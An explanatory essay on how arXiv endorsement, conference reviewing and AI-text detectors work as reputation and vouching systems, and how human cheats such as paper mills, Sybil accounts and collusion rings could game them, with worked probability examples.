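# Vouching and reputation systems for scholarly submissions, and how they are gamed

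## What vouching, reputation and fake accounts mean in scholarly publishing

Preprint servers, journals and conferences receive more papers than their staff and volunteers can read closely, so they also consider who submitted each one. An established researcher may vouch for a newcomer, or an author with a good record may get a quicker check. This takes little effort and works well when people are honest, but it also gives dishonest people a reason to fake a good reputation or borrow someone else's.

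### Who checks a paper, and when

A preprint server is a public archive where authors post papers before peer review (the judgement of outside experts) or without it. The largest is arXiv, which began in 1991 and covers physics, mathematics, computer science and some neighbouring fields. An author who submits to a subject area for the first time generally needs an endorsement, a statement by an established author that the person belongs in that area. A moderator, often a volunteer, then decides whether the submission suits the server, without reviewing it in full. arXiv's page *Volunteer Moderators* describes a typical day as 10 papers in about 10 minutes. If a paper looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and the paper goes online. Nobody in this process confirms that the results are right. SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, also moderates papers without peer review and expects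 to post them within three days, according to its *Moderation Policy*.

Journal editors decide whether a manuscript goes to peer review and later whether to publish it, as the Nature Cancer editorial *From the editor's desk* (2021) explains. A refusal at the first stage is called a desk rejection. Manuscripts that pass go to referees, outside experts who read them and advise the editor. Much of this process is confidential. In *Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions*, the publisher Springer Nature states that it will not even confirm whether it has received a paper. There are decent reasons for this secrecy, but it means that outsiders can rarely tell whether an author's name helped.

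Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, which handle thousands of papers against one deadline. According to the NeurIPS handbook (2026), every author and reviewer at this leading machine-learning conference needs a profile on OpenReview, the website that runs the reviewing. A new profile with an institutional email address becomes active automatically, while one without can wait up to two weeks for a moderator. Reviewers then bid on papers by marking the ones they would like to review, and NeurIPS uses the bids to match papers with reviewers. Area chairs and senior area chairs supervise the reviewing. Reviewers do not see the authors' names, so fame should matter less than at many journals, and a cheat therefore has more to gain from choosing who reviews the paper.

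### Why a person's standing stands in for quality

*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) cites an average silent reading speed of about 238 words a minute. At that speed, a 7,000-word paper takes half an hour to read once, without checking proofs or rerunning analyses. An arXiv moderator has a minute for each paper, which is enough time to read roughly the abstract.

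Writing used to be slow too, so a fluent, well-structured manuscript was some evidence that its author had done real work. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, considers that link broken now that polished text takes no effort to produce. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) reports that a fully autonomous AI system wrote a manuscript that exceeded the average human acceptance threshold at a workshop of ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. It also cites a finding that AI generated 21% of the reviews at a major AI conference, so even a paper with a full set of reviews may have had few human readers.

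Papers have become cheaper to produce, and submissions have risen as a result. Monthly submissions to arXiv have doubled in two years. Its moderators used to restrict anyone who submitted far faster than a person could plausibly write, but Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, acknowledges that this practical limit is now "up for debate". NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Reviewers are so scarce that ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers on language technology, now requires authors to register as reviewers. Its *Announcement for authors and reviewers submitting to January ARR* (2025) states that papers whose authors do not register will be rejected unread.

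Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, presents a small economic model in which a reader can ignore a paper, trust it, or check it and use it only if it is correct. The author's reputation, ρ, is the probability that a paper by that author is correct. Using a correct result is worth V, using a wrong one does damage D, and checking reduces the reader's gain by c. The expected gain is zero from ignoring, ρV − (1 − ρ)D from trusting, and ρV − c from checking. The reader therefore does best to ignore authors whose reputation is below c/V, trust those at or above 1 − c/D, and check the ones in between.

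With V = 1 and D = 2, the values in Kuhle's illustration, readers check authors with reputations between 0.4 and 0.8 if checking costs 0.4. If it costs 0.6, they check only those between 0.6 and 0.7, and at two thirds they check nobody. Because a field has a fixed amount of attention, a flood of easily produced papers pushes the cost of checking up towards that point. Readers then skip unknown authors and read well-known ones without checking their work. At a journal, editors would desk-reject outsiders and accept insiders on reputation.

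Some evidence suggests that names already work this way. Kuhle cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues (2022) in which referees judged one paper under different bylines. When the only listed author was a Nobel laureate, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% when no author was listed and 65% when only the laureate's junior co-author was. This doesn't make the referees irrational, since a laureate's papers may well be better on average, but the 42-point gap between the two names shows how much a submitter can gain by getting a prominent name on a paper.

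The model assumes that nobody cheats. It treats reputation as the true chance that an author is right, whereas real reputations rest on publication lists, affiliations and endorsements, all of which people can forge or buy. As checking takes more effort, the reputation an author needs to be trusted without a check falls (from 0.8 to 0.7 in the example). If some authors cheat, this makes a sufficient reputation easier to fake and the fake less likely to be discovered. Kuhle also shows that if tools reduce the effort of checking faster than the effort of writing falls, readers go back to checking established authors and start reading outsiders again.

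### Vouching and earned reputation

Vouching means that an established person states that a newcomer or a paper deserves to be let in. Vouching for a person can cover their future work. Endorsement at arXiv, for example, admits a person to a subject area, so it also covers later papers that the endorser may never see. Vouching for a single paper is safer for the voucher because it promises nothing about the author's later work, but it takes up established people's time again with every paper.

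Earned reputation does not depend on someone vouching for a person. A reputation system is a set of rules that turns a person's record into a score or status, which then determines how much others trust them. On eBay, for example, a buyer who has never met a seller can look at the score that earlier buyers left. Prost distinguishes reputation, which is collective and which anyone can compute, from trust in the narrow sense, which one person has in another and may base on private experience. Reputation scores can become less informative. Prost notes that eBay feedback is overwhelmingly positive and largely reciprocal, because people fear retaliation if they complain. Newcomers also have no score, however good they are.

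The reliability of a vouch depends heavily on the stake, which is what the voucher loses if the person or paper turns out to be bad. A club member who proposes a thief loses face, and perhaps the right to propose anyone else. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, voting an answer down takes one point from the voter's own reputation, to discourage careless votes. Someone with no stake loses nothing by vouching, so a stranger can get a vouch by asking often enough.

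Some venues also use an automated filter, software that flags submissions as probably machine-written, fraudulent or unsuitable. In 2026 NeurIPS ran Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, on its track for position papers. Pangram splits a paper into segments, flags each one it gives a probability above 0.75 of containing AI-generated text, and scores the paper by the percentage flagged. Of 969 submissions, 273 (28.2%) scored 100%. NeurIPS warned that a score of 100% indicates substantial use of AI in many parts of a paper and does not mean that a machine wrote all of it. The score also does not measure the quality of the work. A sound submission that the filter flags is a false positive, and an unknown author has few ways to get such a paper reconsidered.

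One proposal is to let established authors vouch for papers that a filter has flagged, so that sound work gets past the software without moderators having to read everything. How well this works depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a sound paper gets a vouch divided by the probability that a bad one does. Suppose that 20 of every 100 flagged papers are sound, and that 60% of the sound papers and 10% of the bad ones get a vouch. The ratio is 6, and 12 of the 20 papers that get through are sound. If authors of bad papers learn where to find a willing voucher and 40% of them succeed, the ratio drops to 1.5, and 12 of the 44 papers that get through are sound. It is hard to settle by argument whether the ratio would stay high once a vouch became worth having, but people have been gaming vouches and reputations for decades, and that history provides some evidence.

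### Five ways to cheat

The attacks on such systems come in five main kinds.

- Sybil attack: one actor runs many accounts that pass for separate people.
- Collusion: real, distinct people secretly agree to favour one another, forming a collusion ring.
- Purchase: someone buys a trusted account, or pays its owner for a favour such as a vouch or a kind review.
- Whitewashing: a person with a bad record drops the account and starts again under a new one.
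- Building trust to abuse it: a person behaves well until others stop checking, and then cashes in.

All five appear in Prost's threat list, which also includes unfair attacks on competitors, raters who copy the expected majority, and bots working at machine speed. A cheat can combine them. A paper mill (a business that sells manuscripts, authorship slots or acceptance) might both run fake accounts and pay real editors.

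In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. The name comes from *Sybil*, a 1973 book by the American journalist Flora Rheta Schreiber about a woman in treatment for what psychiatrists then called multiple personality disorder. "Sybil" was the woman's pseudonym. Some three decades later, Brian Zill, a colleague of the computer scientist John Douceur at Microsoft Research, suggested the name for the attack. The name caught on after Douceur used it in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) for a weakness of peer-to-peer networks, in which computers share work without a central operator.

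### Why proof of identity is not proof of honesty

Douceur distinguished an entity, the actual party, from an identity, the name it presents. The networks he discussed protected data by storing copies on several computers, which is useless if they are all one machine under different names. Similarly, an editor who consults three referees gets only one person's opinion if the same person controls all three accounts.

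Proving that accounts belong to distinct real people solves this problem. The survey *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) recommends tying each account to a unique real-world identifier to remedy both sybil attacks and whitewashing, since a person who can register only once cannot escape a bad reputation by opening a new account. Somebody must issue or check the identifiers; Douceur proved that without a central authority, sybil attacks remain possible except under unrealistic assumptions. The institutional email address that speeds up getting an OpenReview profile is a weak version of such a check. It ties an account to an employer, but one person may have addresses at two universities and an honest independent researcher may have none.

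An identity check confirms who referees are, but doesn't reveal what they have privately agreed to do. Three real people who agree to praise each other's papers would all pass, and the editor would receive what look like three independent opinions. NeurIPS therefore has to deal with collusion separately from its profile checks. It acknowledges in its handbook that a small number of reviewers have bid deceptively in past years. Penalties for collusion include rejection of all the papers under consideration and a report to the home institution.

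A new identity check could expose the sale of an established account's login, because someone else now uses the account. It would not detect a researcher who keeps the account and sells only a vouch, since the vouch still comes from the verified owner. Buyers may even pay more for a vouch from a verified name.

Identity can make punishment last for people who build trust in order to abuse it, because they can't shed their names, but it can't predict the abuse. Where people can easily change names, the usual substitute is to distrust everyone new. Prost, following earlier work by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick on cheap pseudonyms, describes this as a social cost, because honest newcomers are treated as possible past offenders until they earn trust.

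Computer scientists have also tried to limit fake accounts by looking at who trusts whom. They choose some accounts to trust from the start, called seeds, and compute trust in all other accounts by following links outward from the seeds. A link of trust from an honest account to a fake one is called an attack edge. If there are few attack edges, even a thousand fake accounts connected through them gain little trust. Prost points out that the defence depends on the assumption that honest people rarely trust fake accounts. In scholarly publishing, a busy professor can create an attack edge by endorsing a polite stranger whose account is fake, and a paper mill with enough money can buy more of these links.

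## How arXiv's endorsement system works and how it has been tightened

arXiv runs the best-known vouching scheme in scholarly publishing, but for its first dozen years it managed without one. It began as a way to automate an email list of string theory papers, and most of the people who used it knew each other's work. Steinn Sigurðsson, its scientific director, says in CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026) that early arXiv "ran on reputational risk". Authors waited until a paper was ready, because colleagues would notice mistakes and remember who made a lot of them.

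This restrains only people who have a reputation to lose among the readers. In 2004 arXiv added endorsement, to check that contributors belong to the scientific community without the expense of peer review.

### From request to vote

When authors start a submission in a subject area that is new to them and have no endorsement for it, arXiv gives them a code of six letters and digits, and they must find an endorser to use it. arXiv suggests asking a thesis adviser or a colleague. Failing that, it suggests finding a related paper, preferably one that the manuscript cites, and clicking a link under the abstract to see which of its authors can endorse. *Math Endorsement*, arXiv's guide for mathematicians, adds that the request may include a draft or a link to an ORCID profile, a public record attached to a researcher's permanent identifier.

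The endorser types the code into a form, votes yes or no, and can add a comment. Only arXiv's administrators see the vote, though an author who has asked just one person can probably guess it. One yes vote lets the author submit to a whole endorsement domain, which in most fields is a broad area such as condensed matter or quantitative biology. General physics instead has separate domains for specialities such as accelerator physics and medical physics.

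An author needs only one yes, so the check gets weaker as the author asks more people. Suppose each endorser says yes to a sound newcomer 60% of the time and to a bad one 5% of the time. If each newcomer asks one person, the sound one is 12 times as likely to be endorsed. If each asks 20 people, the sound one is almost certain to be endorsed, but the bad one has a 64% chance, so the sound one is only about 1.6 times as likely to be endorsed.

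arXiv tries to prevent this by calling it inappropriate to email large numbers of endorsers at once, or to keep emailing the same one. It also asks endorsers who refuse to record a no instead of just ignoring the request, and a string of recorded refusals could alert the administrators to someone who is shopping around. A busy professor is likelier to delete the email, though, and that leaves no trace.

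Endorsers should either know the person or see the paper, and should make sure that the work suits the subject area. arXiv does not expect them to read the paper in detail or verify its results. They should refuse anyone who is unfamiliar with the basic facts of the field or whose work has no connection with current research. arXiv also tells them to endorse only people who are submitting their own work, not third parties or proxies.

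arXiv can suspend a careless endorser's ability to endorse, and it can revoke the endorsement of a submitter who breaks its rules. Because votes are private, a bad endorsement doesn't damage the endorser's public reputation. Endorsers therefore risk little, since they would lose only a task that some people don't want and that arXiv will remove on request.

### Who becomes an endorser

According to arXiv's help page *How do I become an endorser?*, the software grants endorser status to authors who have enough recent papers linked to their arXiv account. The required number varies by subject but is typically between two and five, and only papers that went online between three months and five years ago count. An endorser must also hold an endorsement for the area. Authors don't apply for the status, and arXiv's staff cannot grant it.

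A doctoral student with three recent arXiv papers may qualify as an endorser, while the editor-in-chief of a leading journal who posts nothing on arXiv does not. Counting papers makes the rule easy to apply and hard to bend through personal influence, but it also lets anyone who can get a few papers past the moderators become an endorser. arXiv imposes the three-month wait to spare new authors a rush of requests, and the wait also slows down anyone trying to manufacture endorsers.

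### Closing the email route

For years, most academics didn't have to ask for an endorsement because arXiv usually gave one automatically to authors with an email address from a known university or research institute. In effect, their employer vouched for them. But universities also give addresses to students and non-research staff, and nobody there has to approve what they submit to arXiv.

arXiv began to tighten its rules in autumn 2025, starting with the type of paper. In computer science it stopped taking review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review elsewhere, because large language models had made them so easy to produce. In November it also announced that every submission would need an English version, partly because moderators cannot judge papers in languages they can't read.

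Mathematics came next, in December 2025. Mathematicians now get an automatic endorsement only if they have an institutional address and have claimed ownership of an arXiv paper that a co-author submitted. Everyone else needs a personal endorsement. Since 21 January 2026, an institutional address alone has not been enough in any field. Library Learning Space (2026) quotes Ralph Wijers, the astronomer who then chaired arXiv's editorial council, as saying the rule was meant to hold back a growing number of fraudulent submissions. Some of arXiv's help text still describes the email route, so a newcomer may learn of the change only when a submission stalls.

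The claimed-paper route is sensible, because a supervisor who has written a paper with a doctoral student has already vouched for the student in a way. But it also lets an established author help someone in without endorsing them, by adding them as a coauthor. A paper mill could in principle sell this access along with an authorship slot.

The January rule has a larger gap. People who had already posted in a section did not need a new endorsement, so those who had qualified through an email address could keep posting there. Thomas Dietterich, who now chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames much of the overload on a relatively small proportion of authors who submit many low-quality papers. He complains that other people's papers can wait days or weeks as a result (Gault, 2026). If those authors already had accounts, a stricter test for newcomers would not have affected them.

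### One-year bans

In mid-May 2026 arXiv announced one-year bans for authors whose papers contain obviously unchecked AI output. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) gives invented references as an example. In CERN Courier's *arXiv's one-strike rule on AI* (2026), Sigurðsson sets the threshold at "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Invented references would qualify, as would a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. arXiv looks for such papers with a detection algorithm, and readers can report the ones it misses.

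With a threshold this high, arXiv should rarely punish an honest author by mistake, but it mainly catches people who did not read their own paper. Someone who checks the references and deletes the stray notes can submit an equally worthless manuscript without risking a ban. Research integrity experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) supported the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale. Sigurðsson does not claim that detection will stay reliable, since AI tools change and authors adapt to arXiv's measures.

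The ban does give co-authors a stake, because arXiv normally holds everyone on the author list responsible, provided that they agreed to be on it. arXiv lets a collaboration of thousands identify and punish the member at fault, although it may also suspend that person. Sigurðsson says that in several cases somebody has posted a collaboration's paper without clearance, or outsiders have used a collaboration's reputation by putting its name on their own paper without permission. arXiv generally refers people to their institutions for adding authors without the authors' knowledge.

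Authors can apply to return after the year is up. Depending on the reason for the suspension, arXiv may ask for work that has passed peer review at a reputable journal or conference, and it typically lifts this condition after three such papers. The January rule also makes it harder to escape the ban by whitewashing. A new account now needs more than a university address, so a banned author has to find an endorser or a co-author willing to help.

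### Two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month. When announcing the cap, Boboris called it a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use advanced AI tools. An older limit of three submissions in progress at a time still applies. According to theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on the social network Mathstodon, the new limit applies across all subject areas together and counts rejected papers, but not papers that a co-author submits.

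Rejected papers count toward the monthly limit. An author used to lose nothing when a moderator rejected a thin paper, but now that paper uses up half of the month's allowance. This gives anyone with five manuscripts a reason to send the best two first.

The cap also limits people who do good work quickly. Avasthi (2026), in *arXiv Is Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To*, objects that it ties the amount of science on the record to the hours that volunteers can spare. A researcher with automated laboratory equipment and AI agents may move from one question to the next in days, and Avasthi considers the result human science as long as people choose the questions and judge the answers. The principle seems right, but accepting it would not give arXiv more moderators. The 40,363 submissions in September 2026 led to almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

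Researchers can also easily get round a cap on submitters without cheating. telescoper (2026), a blogger on astrophysics, expects large collaborations to have different co-authors submit their papers. Ten people who write together could then post 20 papers a month. Counting every listed author instead would prevent this, but it would restrict the heads of large laboratories and limit a physics collaboration with a thousand members to two papers a month in total.

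### What the submission counts can show

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Growth therefore averaged about 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the last two. In October 2026, the first month of the cap, the total reached a record 42,152, as Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports. That is 4.4% more than in September, while the average rise over the previous two years was about 2.8% a month.

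So the cap did not immediately reverse the trend. It is much harder to say whether it had any effect, because nobody knows how many submissions arXiv would have received in October without it. One month is a short test, and arXiv has set records in October before. The total also combines heavy submitters with people who post once a year, so heavy submitters could have cut back while the number of occasional ones grew. Moderators' hours and the time good papers wait would be better measures, since Dietterich complained about these.

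The effect of the January rule is just as hard to judge from total submissions. Physics Today put the average at roughly 24,000 a month around the time the rule took effect. Monthly submissions passed 30,000 for the first time in March and 40,000 in September, a rise of about two thirds despite the stricter entry requirements. But Boboris reports a sharp increase in submissions per author at open repositories generally. If that explains most of arXiv's growth, the rule might have kept out many bad newcomers and still made little difference to the total. Monthly counts of first-time submitters before and after January would help settle this.

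The growth is also uneven. Gault reports that computer science submissions rose sixfold over two years, while Avasthi reports that rise only for arXiv's artificial intelligence category. Avasthi must be right, because total submissions rose by about 19,800. Computer science could have grown sixfold only if it had made up less than a fifth of submissions in 2024, and its share was much larger.

The economics newsletter paulgp compared growth rates across several sources of papers and found that most had grown much less than talk of a deluge suggests. Machine learning grew 18% a year in both 2022–2024 and 2024–2026, which is hard to reconcile with a sixfold rise in a neighbouring category. Authors choose their own categories, so some of that rise may be papers that would once have gone elsewhere, but shifts between categories cannot explain why arXiv's overall total doubled.

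### How fast fake accounts could multiply

Users who are endorsed can later endorse others, so one fake account could lead to many more. This weakness would not show up in the totals for some time.

Suppose someone gets one fake account endorsed in a field where an author needs three papers to endorse others. The cap allows the account two papers in the first month and the third in the second. The third paper must then be three months old, so the account can endorse others after four months at the earliest, or about five if there are delays. If it endorses five more fake accounts, and each of those does the same in turn, there are 5 new accounts after 5 months, another 25 after 10 months and another 125 after 15 months. Together, the 155 new accounts could submit 310 papers a month without exceeding the cap.

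This calculation leaves out the moderators. For the chain to get that far, the original account and the first 30 new ones must each get three fake papers online, 93 in all, without any being stopped. Suppose instead that each fake paper gets through with probability *p*, and that arXiv closes an account the first time it refuses one. An account then becomes an endorser with probability *p*³, and each generation is on average 5*p*³ times as large as the one before. If 90% of the papers get through, the expected numbers of new accounts in the three generations are about 4, 13 and 48. If half get through, the generations shrink on average and the chain dies out. The chain is expected to grow only if more than about 58% get through.

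Much depends on the assumption that one refusal closes the account. In practice, arXiv tells authors whose work it has declined to expect closer scrutiny, and it may ask some of them to publish in conventional journals first. If a refusal only used up one of the submissions allowed each month, an account with half of its papers refused would need about six attempts to get three online. Each generation of the chain would then take about three months instead of two, but the chain would keep growing. What arXiv does to an account after a refusal may therefore matter more than how many bad papers its moderators spot.

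Revocation can undo the damage. arXiv knows who endorsed whom, so when it finds one fake account it can look at the person who let it in and at everyone it let in later. Removing one of the first five accounts and all its descendants would eliminate 31 of the 155, and tracing the endorsement back to the original account could eliminate all of them. arXiv's rules permit this but don't require it, and it takes staff time. Unlike some designs from computer science, the system also doesn't weaken trust as it passes along a chain, so an endorsement from the last account in the example admits a newcomer just as well as one from somebody who has posted since 1991.

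A cheat might decide that 93 passable papers are too much trouble and instead persuade or pay a genuine endorser. Because the endorsement would come from a real account, administrators would have to look for patterns, such as one person endorsing many strangers from different institutions. Someone who sold endorsements only twice a year would be very hard to notice.

### An endorser's own rules

Since January, more of the checking has fallen on the people who receive endorsement requests. Monperrus receives many, and the number has grown since generative AI arrived. Monperrus has published an *ArXiv Endorsement Protocol* with three conditions, and endorses only applicants who meet all of them. Applicants must have a LinkedIn profile with the site's identity verification badge, send a complete draft of the paper rather than just an abstract, and pass an automated AI review, which Monperrus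 runs on the draft to check its basic soundness, clarity and fit with the subject area.

This is stricter than arXiv's own standard, which requires only that an endorser know the person or see the paper. It should stop most fake accounts, as long as LinkedIn's verification is sound. It would be less effective against a real person submitting a fluent, machine-written paper, because the profile would be genuine and an AI reviewer might well find the text clear and relevant. Honest applicants who don't use LinkedIn would fail at the first step.

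Endorsers can set such conditions or none at all, so a careful endorser protects arXiv only from the people who ask that endorser. Somebody Monperrus turns down can write to another author on the list, which brings back the problem of asking 20 people.

### Newcomers without contacts

A doctoral student can usually ask a supervisor for an endorsement, but someone who works outside a university may have nobody to ask except strangers, who have good reason to be suspicious. Commenting on the January rule, the forum user mindcrime supported arXiv's reasons for it but worried about independent researchers, who already faced a high bar, "scrambling for an endorsement".

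The *Open Letter* (2026), by an independent researcher, argues more formally that endorsement has what it calls a structural disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral rule burdens some groups more than others. In January, the researcher had sent arXiv's support desk six questions about how arXiv governs the system and proposed a provisional route, in which arXiv would hold a newcomer's paper while its own reviewers decided. According to the letter, arXiv did not address the substance, and replied "we cannot make exceptions" when the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation.

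arXiv's general answer to people who cannot find an endorser is that they can still post papers on their own websites or submit them to journals. This is true, but it doesn't help much with the problem. A paper on a personal website will reach few of the people who read arXiv every morning, and a journal may take months. Journal articles do not count towards endorsement either, so an author with ten of them and nothing on arXiv still has to ask somebody.

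The refusal to make exceptions is easier to defend. If support staff let people in whenever they gave a convincing reason, dishonest applicants would learn which reasons work. The proposed provisional route avoids this problem because moderators would judge the paper itself, but it would also give them back work that endorsement is supposed to spare them. A small trial, with a fixed number of places each month, would show how many sound papers the rule keeps out. arXiv can't find this out without something like a trial, because moderators never see a paper whose author never finds an endorser.

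SocArXiv, the social science server, restricted submissions by topic instead. In November 2025 it stopped taking new papers on AI models and related subjects for about three months, although it still considered some empirical social research on AI case by case. Cohen (2026), its director, explains in *SocArXiv releases AI policy* that the pause was meant to ease the pressure on moderators, encourage authors to submit AI papers elsewhere, and give the server time to write a policy.

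SocArXiv is also small enough to manage without endorsers. It accepted 3,162 new papers in 2025, fewer than the number of submissions arXiv now receives in three days. A pause by topic is crude because it turns away good papers along with bad ones, but it does not depend on whom the author knows. During those three months, professors and unknown authors alike had to take sound papers proposing new AI models elsewhere.

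## Proposals to let established authors vouch for papers that a filter has flagged

SocArXiv's pause turned away every paper on certain topics, and arXiv's endorsement rule holds up newcomers regardless of the quality of their work. An automated filter can be more selective, because it holds back only the papers that look suspect. An established author can then vouch for a flagged paper, which sends it on to ordinary moderation or review. Flagged papers that nobody vouches for stay out.

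An established author's vouch would only cancel the flag, so moderators or reviewers could still reject the paper. Most authors would never need a vouch. A venue would still have to decide who counts as established, whether vouchers must have read the paper, and what they lose if the paper proves worthless.

### Who has proposed what

Nobody seems to have published this design in full, although a version in a mailing list or comment thread would be easy to miss. Several published ideas contain parts of it.

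Singh (2025), in an essay for the research institute Data Society, describes both a filter and a vouch but doesn't connect them. The essay draws on a conversation with Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded arXiv, who has been building detectors to pick out submissions that a person should look at more closely. The detectors use signals such as text density, patterns in very common words and traces of machine translation. Singh also wants a discussion about sending all first-time submissions to co-authors or colleagues who can vouch for a paper's reasoning. Newcomers would then need a vouch whether or not the filter flagged them, and flagged papers would go to a moderator. arXiv has since made endorsement harder to avoid, but it doesn't ask endorsers to check the reasoning.

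Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a different threat in *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming*. Many AI conferences accept a fairly stable share of submissions each year, so someone could flood a conference with worthless machine-written papers to increase the number of places for other papers. If the conference accepts a share α of all submissions and reviewers reject all the fakes, the acceptance rate for human papers becomes α(1 + N_a/N_h), where N_a is the number of fakes and N_h the number of human papers. With α at 25%, adding 2,000 fakes to 10,000 human papers raises this rate to 30%.

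Shan and colleagues estimate that a fake paper costs $2.33 to generate and less than a dollar to submit, so 2,000 would cost under $7,000. They also had software register on OpenReview and submit one machine-written manuscript, which they promptly removed. This shows that the attack is feasible, but they don't report that anyone has carried it out. The attacker would gain little, because every rival's paper gets the same five-point increase in its chance of acceptance. An attacker with 20 genuine submissions could expect only one extra acceptance.

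One proposed defence is a reputation score that authors build up through good submissions and reviews. New authors and those with low scores would need an endorsement from someone with a high score before they could submit. If a conference flagged a paper and confirmed that it was machine-generated or fraudulent, every listed author would lose a lot of reputation. As described, the penalty would not affect an endorser who isn't a listed author.

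*Traxia* (2026), a framework for scientific publishing by AI agents, does put the voucher's reputation at risk. Participants stake a chosen amount of reputation on a piece of work. They lose reputation in proportion to the stake if the work is later retracted, and gain in the same proportion if it scores well enough on reproducibility. Prost also proposes staked assessments. Tying the loss to retraction is a weakness because many bad papers, especially preprints that few people read, are never worth anyone's trouble to retract.

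Another suggestion, posted by naasking on the programmers' forum Hacker News in November 2025, is that people review only those filtered papers whose authors appeal. Each appeal would require a donation to arXiv, refunded only if the appeal succeeded. Alternatively, failed appeals would lead to bans of one month, then three, nine and 27. Authors would have a way past the filter and a reason not to abuse it, but they would risk their own money or access, and nobody would vouch for them. The bans would do little against people who can open new accounts, and the deposit would keep out some honest people without money.

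*AI-generated conference submissions* (Tiwari, 2026) quotes the 2026 rule of the AI conference IJCAI, which charges $100 per submission but waives the fee for papers whose authors appear on no other submission. The waiver helps newcomers, but it also means that submitting 2,000 fake papers would cost about $200,000 under one name and nothing under 2,000 fake names.

### Why a filter needs a way back

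The audit of position papers at NeurIPS in 2026 shows how much a filter's results can depend on its settings. With Pangram's usual segments of 250 to 350 words, 42.7% of the submissions scored 90% or more and 28.2% scored 100%. When the organisers reran Pangram with segments of about 100 words, those shares fell to 12.7% and 2.16%.

Shorter segments reduce the risk of flagging a long passage because of a few machine-written sentences, but they miss more machine-written text. The organisers tested both settings on ten papers they had generated with ChatGPT. All ten scored 100% with the long segments. With the shorter ones, seven scored 90% or more and none scored 100%.

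The organisers used the shorter segments and rejected 178 papers without the usual right of appeal. They rejected 77 of these solely for scoring 90% or more. Another 79 scored at least 80% and had some other evidence against them, such as an author with another rejected submission. The remaining 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had either denied using AI or declared nothing. The organisers were therefore already using an author's other papers as evidence, but only against the author.

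Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90% with no other mark against them. Their authors could appeal by supplying a version history showing the text before the AI edits, after them and as submitted, which would be hard for anyone who had not kept drafts. A vouch would not have helped much either, because the track required people to write their papers substantially themselves, and a colleague who finds a paper sound usually has not seen the author write it. Vouching is better suited to venues that treat a flag as a warning of poor quality than to venues that forbid machine-written text.

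Detectors rarely mistake purely human writing for machine writing. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) ran the detector Pangram on 5,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS had published before ChatGPT existed, and it labelled one as machine-written. They also had 23 language models rewrite other abstracts from the journal. Pangram missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a newer model from Meta.

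Nakajima and Mizuno also built their own detectors. One version ran 23 detectors side by side, each trained on one model, and flagged an abstract if any of them did. It caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts, compared with about 1% for each detector alone. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. A venue can therefore reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, and it has to check again whenever a new model comes out. On 30 September 2026, Pangram retired the version used in this test.

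Detectors sometimes label human writing as fully AI-generated when AI was used only to polish it. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) had language models improve the grammar and flow of human-written peer reviews. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews as fully AI-generated, and GPTZero, a competitor, labelled 3.4% that way. Saha and colleagues warn against applying these rates to whole papers. A review is about 350 words long, while a paper contains many segments, and a detector would have to be wrong about most of them to mislabel the paper. That is unlikely if the errors are independent, but one author's style might cause the same mistake throughout a paper, and their data don't show whether this happens.

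Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would flag sound papers, because some good researchers let AI write much of the final text. In the NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets, the share of sampled papers scoring 50% or more on Pangram rose from 5.6% in 2025 to 43.7% in 2026. It would be surprising if nearly all of those papers were bad. Sound papers written largely by AI are probably a much larger source of false positives than human text that the software mistakes for AI writing.

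In *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026) show that the number of innocent people a filter accuses also depends on how common the offence is. Suppose a detector catches 80% of rule-breakers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 20,000 submissions, it flags 800 offenders and 190 innocent authors if 5% break the rule, but 160 offenders and 198 innocent authors if only 1% do. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia also point out that a bare score gives an accused author nothing to rebut. They want venues to set a limit on false accusations in advance and to let authors contest a finding before any penalty.

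The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, takes a milder approach. It runs the AI-text detector Pangram on posts and labels them as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, and people who disagree with a label can ask the moderators to review it. A wrong label is annoying, but the post stays readable, so a preprint server that excludes flagged papers needs a better remedy for mistakes.

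### What happens to 40,000 papers

Suppose a server receives 40,000 papers, about as many as arXiv does in a month, and 20% of them are bad. If a filter flags 80% of the bad papers and 5% of the sound ones, it flags 6,400 bad papers and 1,600 sound ones. A fifth of the flagged papers are therefore sound, even though the filter is right about most submissions.

If a filter flags 1,600 sound papers and 6,400 bad ones, and established authors vouch for 70% of the sound papers and 5% of the bad ones, a sound paper is 14 times as likely as a bad one to find a voucher. The server then releases 1,120 sound papers and 320 bad ones, so 78% of the released papers are sound. If people submitting bad papers get better at finding vouchers and 30% succeed, a sound paper is only 2.3 times as likely to find one. The server then releases 1,920 bad papers with the same 1,120 sound ones, and only 37% of the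 released papers are sound.

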